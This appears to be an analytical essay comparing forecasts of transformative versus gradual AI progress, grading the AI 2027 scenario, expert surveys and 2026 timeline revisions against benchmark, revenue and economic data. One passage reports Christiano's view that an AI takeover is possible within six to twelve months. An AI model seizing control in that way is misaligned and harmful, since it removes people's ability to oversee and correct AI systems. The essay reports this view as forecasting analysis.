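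To test whether AI can do more open-ended research, his team gave agents a few thousand dollars each and problems that human researchers had already studied but whose results they had not yet published. Those researchers could judge the agents' work, and the agents couldn't find the answers online. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first such tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. This is good evidence that agents could not yet replace an independent researcher. A lab may not need such a replacement, though, if it has people to choose the problems and agents to solve them.

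Narayanan also argues that even a lab with self-improving AI would not put everyone out of work, because the rest of the economy would still take decades to adapt. This argument is stronger for jobs than for the race between labs. A lab whose AI research became much faster than its rivals' could build a long lead before most of the economy had adapted to earlier models. It could also use its models in fields such as hacking, where outside institutions impose fewer delays.

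Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". In November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, they announced a research organisation called STABL. One of its main projects is to measure how close AI is to improving itself.

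## How each side's predictions have fared

*AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay both came out twenty months ago, so some of their predictions could have failed by now. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have more impact over the following decade than the industrial revolution. They described the path in stages and gave numbers for many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor gave few dates, which makes their view harder to test.

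| Subject | *AI 2027* | Gradual view | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI beats experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | The same | No |
| Pace of AI research | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | AI speeds up research moderately | A little |
| Adoption | Agents are unreliable at first, but the leading lab earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Many people try AI, but it takes over work slowly | A little |
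| Productivity | Large effects come after AI has automated AI research | Large effects take decades | Not yet |
| Gap between labs | The leader is 3–9 months ahead | Followers stay close | Yes |

A record benchmark score or another ordinary year of productivity growth therefore favours neither side, though people often cite record scores as evidence for the transformative view and ordinary growth as evidence for the gradual one.

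### Forecasts of what AI could do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put 172 questions about AI, climate, disease and nuclear weapons to 169 people. Some were experts in those subjects. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

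| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So their mistake about AI did not come from general pessimism about technology. Open Philanthropy found something similar in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. People underestimated benchmark scores but slightly overestimated economic indicators, though the overestimate could have been due to chance.

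Later forecasts also soon proved too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about a benchmark of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of fifteen, and a commenter noted that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, but the score still came several years earlier than the median expert expected.

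The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024 more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

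Todd concludes that only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done well. That is a good record of predicting capabilities, but it doesn't show that they are right about what a lead is worth.

People who expected fast progress did fairly well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed predictions from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a programming benchmark (88% against an actual 81%) and too low for a cybersecurity one (62% against an actual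 82%).

There is little evidence that the people who forecast benchmarks best are also more reliable about the longer run. In Epoch AI's sample, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend.

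### How "AI 2027" has done

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the predictions for 2025 in its own AI 2027 scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to its predicted speed and found that the overall pace was about 65% of the one predicted. The project used the less favorable of two averages. It averaged by category, and averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% or more.

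Benchmark scores were among the slower measures. The scenario predicted that scores on a programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, by August 2026 the authors estimated that overall progress was at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

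*AI 2027* overestimated the leading lab's advantage, which is the prediction that bears most directly on the value of a lead. It had the leading lab 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025, but its authors judged the real gap to be 0–2 months. A reader objected that even this estimate assumes there is a single leader, when different labs are ahead at different things. Progress had been fast, at roughly two thirds of the predicted speed, but it had not produced the predicted lead.

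The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 have had mixed results so far. It predicted that the leading company would have annual revenue of $55 billion, which Anthropic passed in the third quarter, and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, more than twice Anthropic's in May. The time horizon looks likely to fall well short of the prediction. The scenario's underlying model implied that by December AI would complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability. METR measured three hours and six minutes for Mythos Preview in May. If that doubled every four months, it would reach about twelve hours by the end of the year.

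Even three hours was more than most people had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its expert panel, surveyed in April and May, forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Mythos came close to that before the survey closed. The same experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. At the four-month doubling time, models would reach eight hours in about October 2026.

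### Would faster AI research change the world?

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) separated disagreement about whether AI can make its own progress much faster from disagreement about whether that would have drastic effects on the rest of the world. AI forecasts usually mix the two. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put both questions to 8 people with experience forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters.

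For the first, they asked whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. They measured the advance in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. A model that uses twice the computing power, with algorithms twice as efficient, counts as a fourfold advance.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
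|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The experts and superforecasters would nearly agree about acceleration if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters still doubted it. If AI only beat people at research tasks lasting a day, the forecasts would change little, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

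The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely on the second question. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts gave each event a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast.

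The medians are fragile because there were only eighteen participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. But a much larger survey shows the same split. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) covers 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and expected the American economy to be growing by about 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecasts.

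The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress. Assuming it happened, they forecast economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and about ten million fewer jobs. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), nearly all the variance in forecasts came from disagreement about the effects of a given level of capability, and only 5.2% from disagreement about AI's capabilities.

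Other economists get far larger effects from similar assumptions. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic's research institute, modelled three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and the economy grows by 15% a year. The surveyed economists expected less than a quarter of that growth from rapid progress, and they expected it twenty years later. The disagreement is about how much the remaining human tasks hold the economy back, so better measurements of AI won't settle it.

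### Growth, productivity and pay

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. The government had revised the figure upwards, partly because of business investment in AI. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and that growth rate was near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now.

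The growth figure mostly measures the construction of AI, not its use. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported equipment. Statisticians add the whole sum to investment and subtract the imports, so the project raises GDP by $4 billion before anyone uses the data centre. If the company spends the same amount the following year, the *level* of GDP stays higher but the project adds nothing more to growth. Investment can therefore raise growth only while it keeps rising. Such a boom is compatible with both views, and with the view that it is a bubble.

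Output per hour is a more relevant measure, but AI's effect on it would still be hard to see. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had predicted. If those tasks took up 5.7% of working time and AI cut that time by a quarter, it would have saved about 1.4% of all working hours. Over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which other influences could easily hide. Firms that are still reorganising may also be producing less measured output per hour, as the J-curve implies. The figures can rule out a large productivity boom so far, but neither side predicted one by 2026.

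The fall in workers' share of income looks more dramatic. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 may be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. AI replacing workers could explain this, but so could enormous profits at chipmakers and cloud companies, even if nobody had lost a job. If total income rises by 5% and pay by 4%, workers' share falls from 50% to 49.5% even though they are better off. To tell these explanations apart, economists have to look at particular workers and firms.

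Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about AI's effect on workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time but had close to zero effect on earnings and hours.

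Both results can be true, because a fall in hiring among the young barely changes the average for all workers. The cause is harder to establish in the American study. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, then interest rates rose, so young programmers would have fared badly even without AI. The study compares workers within the same firm, which helps but can't account for every difference between junior and senior jobs. At the big technology companies, people with up to a year's experience make up 7% of new hires, down from 15% in 2023. Some of the forecasting institute's panelists blamed AI for this, and others blamed the wider economy. Both studies describe models far weaker than those of late 2026.

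Revenue is the one economic measure that has clearly exceeded expectations. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters later expected a combined $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Patel remarked that models become more *impressive* as fast as AI optimists predict, but more *useful* only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thought the 2025 results, apart from revenue, largely supported him.

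That exception is awkward for the gradual view, since customers don't usually pay for things they can't use. But a few heavy users supply most of the labs' business revenue, so that revenue can grow several-fold in a year while most of the economy has hardly begun to reorganise.

### The revisions of November 2026

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their expected dates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a lab's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slight further changes.

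Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts years earlier. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a lab would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, to arrive probably in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

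The biggest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times

That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 covers only software research, while 1.7 covers all progress, including what comes from extra chips. If software normally supplies half of the progress, an overall pace of 1.7 would require software to improve about 2.4 times as fast as normal, which is above the scenario's 1.9.

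They then estimated the arrival date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent trend in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from lab employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The date was somewhat later if they also assumed that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May. They published quickly and described parts of the analysis as highly preliminary.

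In August, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model gave a probability below 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. At 4%, the odds against are 24 to 1, so METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with that speed-up as without it just to make the odds even. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. Anyone who trusted the model should therefore have suspected the measurement. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that the model was wrong, which is reasonable after a year in which AI so often beat forecasts, but it means that their new dates depend on a model that had just failed.

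Others revised their forecasts in the same fortnight. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. Patel cites METR's report, OpenAI's spending on agents, and Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The run of results in mathematics seems to have influenced Patel most.

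Christiano's 2018 essay argued that AI would transform the economy smoothly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until safety work catches up. The change is striking, but it doesn't contradict the earlier essay, since smooth progress can also be fast.

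Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

Some sceptics saw much the same evidence and did not change their views. Nostalgebraist still explained it by training methods, and Garicano and Imas thought the rising cost of progress mattered more than its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a breakthrough in the lab would not change their minds. The economists in the large survey have a similar reason not to change theirs, because most of them would forecast moderate growth even if they accepted everything METR found.

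### Several forecasts from the same evidence

Four well-informed revisions in the same month look like strong confirmation. How much they add depends on how far the forecasters' errors are correlated. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth as much as this many independent forecasts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Four forecasts with no correlation count as four. With a correlation of 0.8 they count as about 1.2.

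Nobody has measured how correlated the new forecasts are, but the correlation must be high. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as its main reason, Patel cites it first, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's predictions as a response to it. The report depends on Anthropic's own capability index and on evidence that Anthropic redacted, which none of these forecasters could check. The other figures they cite come from the same two labs. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, all the new forecasts are too early for the same reason.

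The mathematics is better evidence in one respect, because anyone can check a proof, but it doesn't show how closely AI research resembles mathematics. OpenAI's pretraining losses also show a sharp change in 2026. They were published on 22 November, after most of these revisions, and are partly independent of METR's report because they come from a different lab and measure something else. The case for *some* acceleration therefore no longer depends on a single company, though the claim that AI caused most of it still depends heavily on METR's judgement.

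### What would tell the two views apart

The next four years should produce several results on which the views differ.

| By | Observation | If AI is about to transform its own research | If the gradual view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Anthropic's pace compared with 2024–25 | Well above double, and rising | About double, or slower |
| End of 2027 | A lab could do without human researchers | Probably | No |
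| End of 2027 | Gap between the two best labs | Widening, at least in capability | A few months at most, with changes of leader |
| End of 2028 | Two years of progress equal to 2018–2023 | Yes | Probably not |
| 2030 | Annual growth of the American economy | Possibly as high as 15% | About 2.5% |

The fourth test is METR's survey question. The last two-year period that could satisfy it begins in January 2027, so progress would have to average three times its old rate through 2027 and 2028.

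The forecast that AI will be able to replace a lab's researchers by the end of 2027 would provide stronger evidence if it came true than if it failed. Suppose one person gives it a 60% chance and another gives it 5%. If it comes true, the first person will have given that outcome twelve times the probability the second did, which is strong evidence for the first person's view. If it fails, the second will have given that outcome only about 2.4 times the probability the first did. A failed forecast should therefore weaken the case for rapid self-improvement but fall far short of refuting it. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether the forecast has come true, since a lab could keep its researchers for safety or legal reasons. A useful clue would be whether the lab still hires new ones at tens of millions of dollars a year.

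The growth figures will settle the dispute only if they are extreme. Growth of 15% would end the argument, but growth of 3.5% could come from AI, a building boom or an ordinary recovery. Economists would need to check whether that slower growth had continued after data-centre spending levelled off.

The gap between labs matters more to the value of a small lead than any of these. It could stay small even if every other prediction in the transformative column came true, because two or three labs might automate their research within weeks of one another. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. In that case, the lab that had paid most to be first would have little time to profit from its lead.
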